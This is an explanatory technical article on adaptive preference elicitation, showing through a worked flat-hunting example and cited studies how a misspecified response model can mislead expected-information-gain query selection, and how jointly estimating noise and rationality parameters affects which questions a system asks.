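# Detecting a wrong response model during adaptive preference elicitation

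## How adaptive preference elicitation works and what its response model assumes

Adaptive preference elicitation is a method for learning what a person wants by asking questions one at a time and choosing each question based on the earlier answers. A question, or query, usually offers two options, and the person picks one. The method belongs to Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics in which experiments are chosen for the information they are likely to yield. Its appeal is that it can learn a person's preferences with fewer questions. Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so a system that chooses its questions carelessly may need thousands of comparisons.

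An adaptive elicitation system has to infer a person's preferences from their answers. To do this it needs a response model, which gives the probability of each answer for each set of preferences the person might have. If someone picks the flat that is more expensive but closer to work, she may care a lot about her commute, or she may have clicked the wrong button. The response model determines in advance how much weight the system gives each explanation.

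### The loop

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, set out the general scheme. The system represents possible preferences by a parameter θ, and the set of values that θ can take is its hypothesis space. It starts with a prior p(θ), a probability for each value before any answers. For a query x and a possible answer y, the response model supplies p(y|θ,x). Averaging that over θ gives the predictive probability p(y|x), the system's forecast of the answer. The system picks a query, the person answers, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

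p(θ|y,x) = p(y|θ,x) · p(θ) / p(y|x)

The posterior becomes the prior for the next query, and the loop repeats until no questions are left or asking more is not worth the person's time.

For choices between two options, the usual response model is the logistic choice rule. If option A has value Δ more than option B under θ, the person picks A with probability 1/(1+exp(−βΔ)). The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person picks the better option almost every time, so each answer effectively rules out every θ that disagrees with it. Roboticists often call this the Boltzmann or Bradley-Terry model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note that it is widespread in psychology, economics and AI. They justify it by showing that, among all choice rules that fall short of the best option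 by a given average amount, the Boltzmann rule has maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond that amount. This is a reason to start with the rule when nothing better is known, but not evidence that people follow it.

To pick the query, most systems maximise expected information gain (EIG), the expected reduction in uncertainty about θ. The unit of uncertainty is entropy, H, which for a yes-or-no event of probability p is −p·log₂p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p): one bit at p = 0.5, zero when the outcome is certain. There are several equivalent formulas for EIG, and the most useful here is

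EIG(x) = H[p(y|x)] − E_θ( H[p(y|θ,x)] )

that is, the entropy of the predicted answer minus the entropy that would remain, on average, if θ were known. A query scores well when the system cannot predict the answer but could if it knew the person's preferences.

The subtraction steers EIG away from questions that the response model predicts the person will find hard to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that has to learn how fast it should move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. An older criterion, which aims to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The answer would in theory halve the range, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. The paper also proves that a query with two identical options is a global optimum of the older criterion but a global minimum of EIG. Users in its experiments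 found the EIG questions easier. However, the calculation measures ease only according to the response model, because the second term in the formula comes entirely from that model.

### A flat-hunter and an assistant

Suppose a woman is looking for a flat, and an assistant wants to learn how she trades rent against commuting time. It values a flat at −(1−θ)·r − θ·c, where r is the monthly rent in hundreds of euros, c is the commute in tens of minutes, and θ is the weight on commuting. She would pay €100 a month to save ten minutes if θ = 0.5, and about €233 if θ = 0.7. The assistant considers five values of θ, gives each a prior probability of 0.2, and fixes β at 2.

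Its first query compares flat A, which costs €1,200 and is 20 minutes from work, with flat B, which costs €1,000 and is 40 minutes away. A is two units more expensive and two units closer, so Δ = 4θ − 2.

| θ (weight on commute) | Δ | Chance of choosing A | Prior | Posterior if she picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.6 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
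| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The predictive probability of A is 0.5, so the predicted answer has an entropy of one bit. If θ were known, the remaining entropy would be 0.24, 0.65, 1, 0.65 or 0.24 bits, depending on the row, and 0.56 on average. The EIG is therefore 0.44 bits. If the choice is instead between a flat at €1,110 and 29 minutes and one at €1,100 and 30 minutes, the answer is just as unpredictable, but it would be almost as unpredictable with θ known, so the EIG is only 0.002 bits. The EIG is exactly zero if one flat costs €1,000 and is 20 minutes away and the other costs €1,200 and is 40 minutes away, because every θ gives the same 98% chance of choosing the cheaper, closer flat.

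She picks B. For θ = 0.7, Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability of 0.2 × 0.168 / 0.5, or about 0.07, and the other rows are calculated the same way. The average of θ falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The entropy of the assistant's beliefs about θ falls from 2.32 to 1.88 bits, a drop of 0.44, which matches the value from the EIG formula.

The assistant has done well by its own measure, but it has no variable for quiet, which she also cares about. Flat A is on a busy road and flat B is on a side street. Her weight on commuting, relative to rent, is 0.7, and she would accept 20 minutes of extra travel for a quiet flat, so quiet is worth 1.4 units on the scale above. The true difference between A and B is 0.8 − 1.4 = −0.6, and she picks A only 23% of the time. Her choice of B was likely and honest, but the assistant can only treat it as evidence that she minds the rent. It has therefore cut the probability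 it assigns to her true weight of 0.7 from 0.20 to 0.07.

If the assistant now offered the same rents and commutes with both flats on quiet streets, it would give A a probability of 0.24, but the correct probability is 0.83. The mistake also affects the choice of the next question. A pair in which the closer flat costs €100 more and saves 30 minutes now has an EIG of 0.25 bits, slightly more than the 0.24 bits for repeating the first query. That pair separates people with θ below 0.25 from people above it, so it is a poor question for someone whose θ is 0.7.

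### What counts as a wrong model

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true process. Their definition is for models that predict a number, but it applies directly to choices, so a response model is misspecified if no θ gives the true answer probabilities across all queries. A bad prior is a milder problem because a right θ still exists, and enough informative answers will usually overcome its low prior probability. Tang and colleagues also observe that active learning uses its model both to select data and to interpret them, so an error in the model affects both.

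Suppose two queries have the same rents and commutes, but both flats are quiet in the first and only B is quiet in the second. She picks A 83% of the time in the first case and 23% in the second. The assistant's model leaves out quiet, so it must give both queries the same probability, whatever the values of θ and β. This is structural misfit, an error in what the model assumes the person values. Tang and colleagues list omitted variables as a common cause of misspecification. Such omissions are hard to avoid in preference elicitation because someone has to specify the attributes before the person has said anything.

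A wrong β does a more limited kind of damage. If the flat-hunter is skimming the listings and her true β is 0.5, then at θ = 0.7 she picks A over B 60% of the time, and the model, with β at 2, expects 83%. Both figures are on the same side of one half, and they always will be, since for any positive β the better option is the likelier choice. What goes wrong is the strength of the evidence. With β at 2, the answer "B" multiplies the odds of θ = 0.3 against θ = 0.7 by about five. With β at 0.5 it multiplies them by 1.5. An assistant that overestimates β becomes sure too fast. (If it treats β as one more unknown and estimates it alongside θ, a constant β of 0.5 is no longer misspecification at all.)

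The model can also assume the wrong shape of noise. Suppose she answers carefully 90% of the time and taps at random the other 10%, a lapse rate λ of 0.1. For the pair in which one flat is both cheaper and closer, her chance of picking the better flat drops from 98% to 93%. However wide the gap between the flats, she still picks the worse one at least 5% of the time, whereas under the logistic rule that probability approaches zero as the gap grows. Lowering β enough to allow for these slips would make the model predict far too much noise on ordinary trade-offs. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) mentions another possible shape, normally distributed errors, which lead to the probit model instead of the logistic one.

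The response model also assumes a rule for combining the attributes. The assistant adds weighted rent to weighted commute, so a large enough discount can make up for any journey. Many people don't choose that way. If the flat-hunter refuses anything more than 45 minutes from work, no discount will change her mind. A weighted sum can imitate this only by exaggerating how much commuting matters to her on short journeys too, so the model is structurally wrong even though it includes all the right attributes.

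Finally, her preferences may change during the session. Halfway through, she learns that she can work from home three days a week, and her θ drops from 0.7 to 0.3. The standard update multiplies all the likelihoods as if one θ had produced every answer, so it tends to settle on a value in between that describes her at neither time. Some systems allow for such changes. For example, the filter that Zhou and Biyik use to train neural reward models lets the parameters take a small random step between answers, with a variance that the designer sets beforehand.

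### Where these models are in use

Robot reward learning is the most developed application. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that carries a cup or a kitchen utensil past people and appliances. The value of a movement is a weighted sum of features, such as distance from the stove, and the robot picks pairs of movements by EIG. The response model has a separate β for each feature on each query, instead of a single β. The robot tells the person which features it is unsure about, then sets β to zero for all the others, on the assumption that the person will ignore them. Someone who is told to watch the distance to a bystander but also considers the distance to a laptop breaks this assumption, and the robot will misjudge her preferences much as the assistant misjudges the flat-hunter's. The paper's simulations cannot show how much this matters, because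 the simulated person ignores exactly the features the model assumes she ignores. In a study with human users, the robot's explanations improved the recovery of people's preferences.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) recommends investment portfolios after a conversation. It assumes a linear utility and, for pairwise questions, uses the logistic rule with a fixed temperature of 0.5 (β = 2). It goes further than most systems in allowing for an incomplete list of attributes. A language model can propose new dimensions during the conversation, and separate rules capture hard limits that weights cannot express. A proposed dimension must map onto measured features, cover something the existing dimensions do not, and be internally coherent. None of these conditions measures how badly the existing dimensions predict the investor's answers. GUIDE found good portfolios faster than two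 earlier systems, but the test used simulated investors whose hidden utility was also linear. In medicine, *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) proposes asking clinicians only about the trade-offs between symptoms, side effects and quality of life that determine which treatment is better for the target patients.

Behavioural experiments use the same method, called adaptive design optimization, with θ standing for the parameters of a psychological theory. Rainforth and colleagues list psychology among the fields where the method has succeeded. They add that its effectiveness depends on how well the model matches reality, and that a heuristic may do better when nobody can build an accurate model.

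In the newest assistants, a language model supplies the answer probabilities. Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, had GPT-4 judge whether an answer was consistent with a product, yes or no, so their response model had no noise. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use graded probabilities. In their test on film tastes, θ is a paragraph describing a viewer. The language model writes a batch of these paragraphs, proposes multiple-choice questions, and gives the probability of each answer for each imagined viewer. The system uses these probabilities in the EIG formula above to score the questions, then asks the one with the highest score. Graded probabilities matter here for the same reason as in the robot's question about speed. The answer to a question about someone's favourite ice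 cream is very unpredictable but provides no information about their taste in films, and only the second term of the formula accounts for this.

After each answer, the system discards any paragraph describing the viewer under which one of her answers so far has a probability below a threshold. A Bayesian update would only lower that description's weight. A single mistaken answer can therefore eliminate the correct description, if the answer was unlikely enough under it, and the system will reject that description again if the language model rewrites it.

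The assumptions about noise, attributes and how they combine are implicit in the language model's probabilities, so there is also no β to inspect. Choudhury and colleagues treat the mismatch as a form of misspecification and test it by having one language model ask the questions and a different one answer. Across 200 viewer profiles, with five questions each, their method still led to better-rated film recommendations than prompting the model to ask good questions, and the advantage was clearest when the two models came from different families. This result is encouraging but limited, because two language models may well share answering habits that a person lacks.

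## Why questions chosen for information can hide a wrong model

An elicitation system can detect that its response model is wrong only if the person's answers depart from the model's predictions. A system that maximises EIG tends not to ask the questions that make a departure easy to see. EIG is high when the hypotheses disagree about the answer and zero when they all agree. But if they all agree and the person answers differently, that answer counts against every hypothesis at once. In *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, MacKay (1992) discussed three measures of expected information and warned that all of them assume a correct hypothesis space, which "may prove to be their main weakness".

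### Two queries

Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses about a person, θ₁ and θ₂. It can ask query A, for which the hypotheses predict opposite answers, or query B, for which they predict the same answer.

| | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "left" under θ₁ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of "left" under θ₂ | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Predictive probability of "left" | 0.50 | 0.95 |
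| Entropy of the predicted answer (bits) | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Average entropy if θ were known (bits) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| EIG (bits) | 0.71 | 0 |
| Surprise if the answer is "left" (bits) | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Surprise if the answer is "right" (bits) | 1.0 | 4.3 |

The surprise of an answer is minus the base-2 logarithm of its predictive probability. An answer with a predictive probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit.

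A system that maximises EIG asks A, and the surprise is then exactly 1 bit whatever the person answers. Her answer would favour a rival model that had predicted it with certainty by a factor of only 2. On B, the answer "right" would favour such a rival by a factor of 20. A single "right" could still be a slip, since its probability is one in twenty under both hypotheses. Three in a row on queries like B would have a probability of about 1 in 8,000 under either hypothesis, which is a good reason to doubt both.

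The same trade-off holds for any query with two options. EIG can't exceed the entropy of the predicted answer, because it equals that entropy minus a non-negative term. If a query has an EIG of 0.71 bits, its less likely answer must have a predictive probability of at least about 0.2, so neither answer can have a surprise above about 2.4 bits. This limit falls as EIG rises.

Later answers can still reveal a wrong model, because early answers change what the model predicts. Say the person answers "left" on A. The probability of θ₁ rises to 0.95, and the predictive probability of "left" on a second query of the same type is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. If she then answers "right", the surprise is 3.4 bits. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would reverse her first answer half the time, but the model predicts a reversal only 9.5% of the time, so a system that counted reversals would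 eventually detect that the model was wrong.

The system would have to count reversals separately, because the posterior doesn't record them. After one "left" and one "right" on A, Bayes' rule returns the two hypotheses to 0.5 each, as if neither question had been asked. The system may not even ask a second A-type query, since its EIG is only 0.17 bits after the first answer and any query that better separates the remaining hypotheses will be chosen instead.

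The assistant in the flat-hunting example is in this position. Its first query gave each flat a predictive probability of 0.5, so the woman's choice of the cheaper flat on the side street had a surprise of 1 bit, which gave no sign that the model was wrong. A question that looked pointless would have been more revealing. Suppose the assistant had offered her a flat on a busy road that costs €1,000 and is 20 minutes from work, and one on a quiet street that costs €1,100 and is 30 minutes away. The first is cheaper and closer by one unit each, so every θ gives it the same 88% chance of being chosen, and the EIG is zero. But quiet is worth 1.4 units to her, and she gives up only 1 unit in price and commute to get it, so she would pick the quiet flat 69% of the time.

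### Why the posterior narrows anyway

The posterior is not a reliable warning sign, because it usually narrows even when the model is badly wrong. Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with each other, so the least bad one gains probability relative to the rest even if all of them are poor.

Let f be the person's true answer probabilities, and let D(f‖θ) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the extra surprise per answer, on average, from predicting with θ instead of with f. Each answer changes the log odds of θ₁ against θ₂, and the average change is

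D(f‖θ₂) − D(f‖θ₁)

If θ₁ is even slightly closer to the truth, the odds in its favour tend to grow exponentially with the number of answers. Shalizi (2009) extended this kind of result to data in which each observation can depend on earlier ones, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*. Under his assumptions, the likelihood of each hypothesis relative to the truth shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to its divergence from the truth, and the posterior weight of a set of hypotheses depends on the smallest rate within the set. Even under a misspecified model, some values of θ capture aspects of the truth better than others (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025, *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*).

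"Closer to the truth" here means closer on the queries the system asked. Suppose the assistant keeps offering pairs like its first one, in which the closer flat is on the busy road. The woman picks the closer flat 23% of the time. Among the assistant's five values of θ, 0.3 fits best, with a prediction of 17% and a divergence of 0.02 bits. The next best is 0.5, with a divergence of 0.22 bits. The odds of 0.3 against 0.5 therefore double about every five answers and are typically around 250 to 1 after 40 answers. If all the pairs had been on equally quiet streets, the posterior would have settled on her true weight of 0.7.

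A finer grid makes the error harder to detect. If θ could take any value between 0 and 1, θ = 0.35 would predict 23% exactly. The assistant would be confident and wrong about her, but its predictions for this kind of pair would be perfect, so no analysis of these answers could reveal the missing attribute. A narrow posterior shows that the answers have separated the hypotheses, but it is not evidence that any of them is right.

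An adaptive system picks each query from past answers alone, so the probability of picking it is the same under every θ and cancels out of Bayes' rule. The posterior is therefore correct given the model, with no correction for how the queries were chosen. Informative queries of any kind will tend to lead to the true θ if there is one. When every θ is wrong, however, which θ the posterior favors depends on the queries, and the system then uses that θ to help choose the next ones.

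### Active learning bias

A system usually learns preferences to predict decisions it never asked about, but EIG about θ does not depend on what those decisions are. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that EIG can therefore favour data with little relevance to prediction. If the model is correct, this mostly wastes time. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied the harm it does when the model is wrong.

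Active learning bias is extra prediction error that arises because adaptively chosen queries don't represent the decisions to be predicted. Researchers had already observed it in other forms of active learning, though not in every case. To measure it, Sloman and colleagues start from a target distribution g, which says how often each decision will come up. The best-fitting parameter θ* is the one with the lowest expected loss over g. Then

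active learning bias = (expected loss after adaptive queries ÷ expected loss of θ*) − 1

so a value of 0.1 means 10% more loss than the model could have achieved with its best setting. Their measure of misspecification is the divergence between the true answer probabilities and those of θ*, averaged over g. It is zero for a correct model. Both quantities require the truth, so an experimenter can calculate them in a simulation but a system can't calculate them during a session.

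In their first simulations, Sloman and colleagues had a learner predict a number y from a number x between 0 and 100. The true relationship is a quadratic curve plus noise with a standard deviation of 100. The learner fits a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic, and only the straight line is misspecified, since a cubic can reproduce any quadratic. They ran 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 observations each for every model. Adaptive sampling reached the lowest achievable loss faster than random sampling for the quadratic and the cubic, but led to worse predictions for the straight line.

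Fitting a straight line shows how choosing questions for information can hide a wrong model. If the learner assumes a straight line, the most informative places to measure are the two ends of the range. A line can pass through the average of the observations at both ends, however much the true curve bends in between, so the residuals look like ordinary noise. Observations in the middle would reveal the bend, but the learner doesn't choose them because they are less informative under the assumed model.

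In linear regression with known noise, the expected information gain (EIG) of a query depends on where the learner has already measured, not on what it found there. The answers therefore can't redirect the search, and the learner could plan the whole sequence of queries before seeing any data. Choice models are better in this respect because the answers do affect which query comes next.

Across the simulated experiments, the bias was larger when the misspecification was larger, and the same happened when the learner fitted a quadratic to a cubic curve. Misspecification seems to increase the bias from any unrepresentative sample, and Sloman and colleagues saw the same pattern when they restricted the range of x in other ways. They had expected larger bias because a more mistaken model would choose worse queries, but that can't be the reason here, since the queries in these simulations are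 the same however wrong the model is.

The simulation closest to preference elicitation uses gambles. Each of 200 randomly generated gambles offers a gain G with probability p and otherwise a loss L, and the simulated person either accepts it or takes nothing. The learner assumes a simple form of expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is

V = p·G^α − (1−p)·(−L)^α

with one unknown parameter, α. It converts V into a chance of accepting with the logistic choice rule at β = 1. The simulated person uses the same choice rule but follows cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices between gambles better. She distorts the probabilities and multiplies losses by an extra factor between 1 and 2. Sloman and colleagues chose her parameters so that no value of α could imitate her, which makes this a structural misfit. They ran 1,000 simulations of 100 queries each and scored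 the learner on its predictions for all 200 gambles.

When the simulated person followed expected utility, adaptive queries found the best α sooner than random ones, and both eventually reached the same result. When she followed prospect theory, adaptive queries led to systematically worse predictions than random queries. Bias again tended to increase with misspecification, though the relationship was weaker than in the regressions.

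Choosing questions by EIG can leave out gambles that would reveal a wrong model. For example, when a gamble offers an even chance of winning or losing $10, the two halves of the expected-utility formula cancel, so every α gives a 50% chance of accepting and the EIG is zero. But a simulated person whose prospect-theory parameters are all in the middle of their ranges accepts it only 33% of the time. A single refusal has a surprise of just 1 bit, but a long run of refusals would show that the model is wrong. Gambles close to this one have a low EIG for the same reason, so an adaptive learner will rarely ask about them, while random selection doesn't avoid them.

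The authors say that their conclusions rest on simulations. The expected-utility learner had only one parameter, so it was less able to fit odd answers than most real systems are. A hundred questions is also more than many people would answer.

### Later tests

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) studied whether active learning suits moral questions, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. Psychologists don't agree on how people make these judgements. The simulated people in the study compared cases with 3 to 15 features. The learner fitted a linear model to between 5 and 50 answers, then predicted 1,000 new comparisons.

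Like the woman who cares about quiet, some of the simulated people used features that the learner couldn't see. The more features were missing, the less accurate the predictions became, and the smaller the difference between adaptive and random queries after 30 comparisons. For others, the weight of one feature depended on another, and adaptive queries kept their advantage only when there were few such interactions. For people who followed if-then rules, adaptive queries did about as well as random ones or worse when there were few features. When there were many features, one of the two adaptive methods did marginally better than random queries.

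These results are milder than those of Sloman and colleagues, since a large misfit mostly cancels the benefit of adaptive queries and only sometimes reverses it. The difference may be partly due to scoring. Keswani and colleagues counted the share of choices that the learner predicted correctly, while the loss in the gambling simulation also penalises confidence in a wrong prediction. A narrow posterior in a wrong model produces this overconfidence.

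Keswani and colleagues also tested two kinds of noise. When they added random error to the difference in value between the two options, Bayesian adaptive queries beat random ones even at high levels of error. When they redrew the person's weights around a fixed average for every question, adaptive queries kept their advantage only if the variation was small. Adaptive questioning was therefore much more robust to errors in reporting a preference than to instability in the preference itself.

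Tang and colleagues, including Sloman, have since revised the explanation of active learning bias. They divide the squared prediction error into three terms, each averaged over the decisions to be predicted: the squared error of the best-fitting hypothesis, the squared difference between that hypothesis and the one the system has learned, and twice the product of the two unsquared differences. Suppose the best-fitting hypothesis predicts 3 units too high. If the system's estimate is another 2 units higher, the squared error is 9 + 4 + 12 = 25. If it is 2 units lower than the best-fitting hypothesis, the squared error is 9 + 4 − 12 = 1. Both estimates are equally far from the best-fitting hypothesis, but in the second case the two errors partly cancel.

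Unrepresentative queries are only part of the cause. Tang and colleagues simulated two tasks, locating a sound source and timing blood samples after a dose of a drug. In both, the selection rule with the best predictions under a wrong model also chose the least representative observations. Making the queries resemble the target decisions is therefore not the only way to reduce the error, or always the best. This result does not justify using EIG, which has no term for either property. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), one of several recent proposals for selection rules that resist misspecification, also starts from the premise that designs optimised under a wrong model can be ineffective or counterproductive.

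All of this evidence comes from simulated people. It shows that adaptive queries can do worse than random ones when the response model is wrong, and that the size of the misfit matters. It does not show how often the misfit is large enough in practice to make adaptive queries worse.

### Assuming more noise

Sloman and colleagues found that simply assuming the answers are noisier than they are can reduce the harm. In the regressions, raising the assumed standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 removed the bias. The noisier model might have helped by changing the queries, so they repeated the test with that model but the original queries. The improvement was nearly identical, which means almost all of it came from the model's less confident predictions.

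In the gambling simulation, lowering the learner's β from 1 to 0.1 while leaving the simulated person's at 1 also reduced the bias. In a third set of simulations, which used yes-or-no answers and a straight line instead of a curve inside the logistic rule, assuming more noise reduced the bias but never removed it.

The system is then better protected against a wrong model, but it learns less from each answer, as Sloman and colleagues note. It is also much less likely to discover that its model is wrong. On query B above, dividing β by ten lowers the predicted chance of "left" from 95% to 57%, and the surprise of "right" falls from 4.3 bits to 1.2. Three "right" answers in a row would now have a probability of about 1 in 13 instead of 1 in 8,000.

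The learner's β was fixed in advance in all of the gambling simulations. Sloman and colleagues left open what happens when the system starts with a range of possible values for β and learns β from the same answers it uses to learn θ.

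## Estimating noise and rationality together with preferences

A system does not have to fix β before the first question. It can treat β as another unknown and learn it from the same answers that it uses to learn θ, and it can do the same with the lapse rate λ. The probability of choosing option A becomes

P(A) = λ/2 + (1−λ)/(1+exp(−βΔ))

The first term covers lapses, in which the person picks A half the time. Bayes' rule works as before, but on combinations of θ, β and λ. With so few parameters, the system can list every combination. Five values of θ, two of β and two of λ make 20 combinations, and each answer changes their weights. Adding up the weights of the combinations that share a value of θ gives the system's belief in that value, averaged over β and λ.

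Suppose the flat-hunter's assistant starts again without assuming that β is 2. It gives equal probability to β = 0.5 and β = 2, and to λ = 0 and λ = 0.1. It asks the same first question, whether she prefers the closer flat A or the cheaper flat B, and she picks B. The probability of her true weight, θ = 0.7, now falls from 0.20 to 0.12, instead of to 0.07 as it did with β fixed at 2. But the expected information about θ from the question also drops, from 0.44 bits to 0.17.

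Her answer gives no information about the noise taken by itself, because every combination of β and λ gave B an overall probability of one half. But the probability of each noise level now depends on her preferences. If θ is 0.9, choosing B was probably a mistake, and the lower β now has a probability of 84%. That probability is only 42% if θ is 0.1, because B was then the natural choice.

The prior on β matters because, after a few answers, some θ usually agrees with all of them, so the likelihood is highest at an infinite β, as if the person never made mistakes. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, which estimates utility and noise by maximum likelihood, caps β. For λ, researchers who measure perception usually allow only small values. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* assumes a rate of 2%,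 while *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* lets the rate vary between 0 and 10%, partly to allow for inattention in older participants.

### What the answers can separate

Choice probabilities depend on β and the weights only through their product. Suppose the assistant gave rent and commuting separate weights of 0.3 and 0.7, with β = 2. Weights of 0.6 and 1.4 with β = 1 would give the same answer probabilities for every question, so the assistant could not tell the two apart from any number of answers. The designer has to fix either β or the scale of the weights.

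The assistant's two weights always add up to 1, which fixes their scale. The utility study also needs to fix a scale, so it sets the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1. Under that convention, its estimates of utility and noise are unique as long as the questions are varied enough. An estimate of β is therefore meaningful only under the convention used to obtain it, and two people's β values can be compared only if both estimates use the same one.

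Even with the scale fixed, one type of question can't separate θ from β. If the flat-hunter had a 70% chance of picking flat A, that would fit both θ = 0.61 with β = 2 and θ = 0.92 with β = 0.5. The assistant needs a second question with a different price per minute saved. Suppose the closer flat costs €400 more instead of €200 and still saves 20 minutes. The chance that she picks it is now 33% under the first pair of values and 68% under the second. Her point of indifference depends on θ and not on β, so questions on both sides of that point locate θ even if β is uncertain.

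Separating β from λ depends on the size of the gap between the options. An error means choosing the option that the person values less.

| βΔ | Error rate, no lapses | Error rate, λ = 0.1 | Error rate, no lapses, β halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 39.0% | 43.8% |
| 2.4 | 8.3% | 12.5% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0% | 0.7% |

Near-indifferent questions provide almost no information about lapses, because a person who is nearly indifferent already chooses almost at random, much as she would in a lapse. For telling a lapse rate of 0.1 from a rate of zero, one question at βΔ = 5 is about as informative as 220 questions at βΔ = 0.5. But a question at βΔ = 5 does not distinguish lapses from a low β, since the two produce similar error rates there. Questions at βΔ = 10 can distinguish them, because lapses still cause errors there but a low β causes almost none.

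If θ is known and there are no lapses, the best question for learning β has a βΔ of about 2.4, where the respondent chooses the better option 92% of the time. The best questions for learning θ are usually near the point of indifference, and no single type of question works well for both.

The lapse rate λ also takes many questions to estimate. Even at βΔ = 5, it takes about 40 questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 between a lapse rate of 0.1 and none, so in a session of ten questions the estimate of λ will mostly reflect the prior. Including λ is still worthwhile, because under the pure logistic rule there is no limit to how much a single mistaken answer can change the odds between two values of θ. With λ = 0.1, every answer has a probability between 5% and 95%, so a single answer can't change those odds by more than a factor of 19.

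### Mistakes as information

Noise can make a person's answers more informative about her preferences. Suppose the assistant knows that θ is either 0.7 or 0.9. Both values favour flat A, so a person who never made mistakes would choose A in either case, and her answer would reveal nothing. A person with β = 2 would choose A 83% of the time if θ is 0.7 and 96% of the time if it is 0.9, so the question has a small EIG of 0.03 bits.

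Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, used this effect to decide which teacher to ask. Their learner had to estimate how people weigh a restaurant's cleanliness, its spiciness and whether it caters for vegans. It could ask any of 21 simulated teachers about each randomly drawn pair of restaurants. The teachers shared the same preferences, but their β ranged from 0 to 4. Choosing the teacher with the greatest expected benefit worked better than always asking the most rational one, asking one at random, or always asking the one with β = 1. The learner tended to start with the more rational teachers, whose answers show which option is better, and to move towards less rational ones, whose mistakes show how much better it is.

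The learner knew every teacher's β in advance, which Barnett and colleagues list as a limitation. Otherwise, a 30% error rate could mean that the options differ little in value or that the teacher is careless, and the learner would have to use some of the information in the mistakes to find out which.

### Choosing questions when the noise is unknown

Once noise is part of the posterior, EIG can mean two different things. The system can maximise the expected information about θ, β and λ jointly, or it can maximise the expected information about θ alone, with the noise averaged out:

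EIG_joint(x) = H[p(y|x)] − E_{θ,β,λ}( H[p(y|θ,β,λ,x)] )

EIG_θ(x) = H[p(y|x)] − E_θ( H[p(y|θ,x)] )

In the second formula, p(y|θ,x) is the answer probability for a given θ, averaged over the values of β and λ that are still plausible for that θ. The joint EIG is never smaller than the EIG for θ alone, and the difference is the information that the answer would give about the noise if θ were known.

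The two rules differ under the assistant's uncertain noise settings. The trade-off pair below is the assistant's first question. The dominated pair compares a flat at €1,000 and 20 minutes with one at €1,200 and 40 minutes, so the first flat is better for every θ.

| Assistant's beliefs | Rule | Trade-off pair (bits) | Dominated pair (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five values of θ equally likely | Joint | 0.22 | 0.09 |
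| All five values of θ equally likely | θ alone | 0.17 | 0 |
| θ = 0.7 at 95%, θ = 0.5 at 5% | Joint | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| θ = 0.7 at 95%, θ = 0.5 at 5% | θ alone | 0.006 | 0 |

At the start, both rules select questions about the trade-off. Once the assistant is fairly sure of θ but not of the noise, the joint rule switches to the dominated pair, which provides information almost entirely about β. It tests for lapses last because a pair extreme enough to isolate them provides little information. For example, comparing the same flat at €1,000 with one at €2,000 and two hours from work provides only 0.02 bits, since the answer is so predictable.

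Under the rule for θ alone, learning about the noise has no value unless the earlier answers have made the noise and the preferences correlated. Suppose those answers have left two equally likely explanations, θ = 0.3 with β = 2 and θ = 0.7 with β = 0.5. She would choose the better flat of the dominated pair 98% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second, so the question now carries 0.11 bits about θ. The trade-off pair is still slightly better, at 0.15 bits. But the rule looks only one question ahead, so it leaves out the benefit of learning β now, which would make later answers easier to interpret.

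Researchers who measure perception face the same choice. In a typical experiment, a participant tries to detect a faint tone, and the psychometric function gives the chance of a correct answer at each loudness. Its threshold corresponds to θ and its slope to β, and it also has a lapse rate. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* describes the psi method, which keeps a posterior over the threshold and slope and picks each stimulus to minimize the expected entropy after the next response. The paper's simulations fix the lapse rate at zero.

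Nicolaas Prins's psi-marginal method adds the lapse rate to the posterior but averages it out before computing the expected entropy, so it follows the second rule. *Bursts of vagus nerve stimulation paired with auditory rehabilitation*, a study of rats with hearing loss, used the method to measure thresholds because lapses vary considerably within and between animals.

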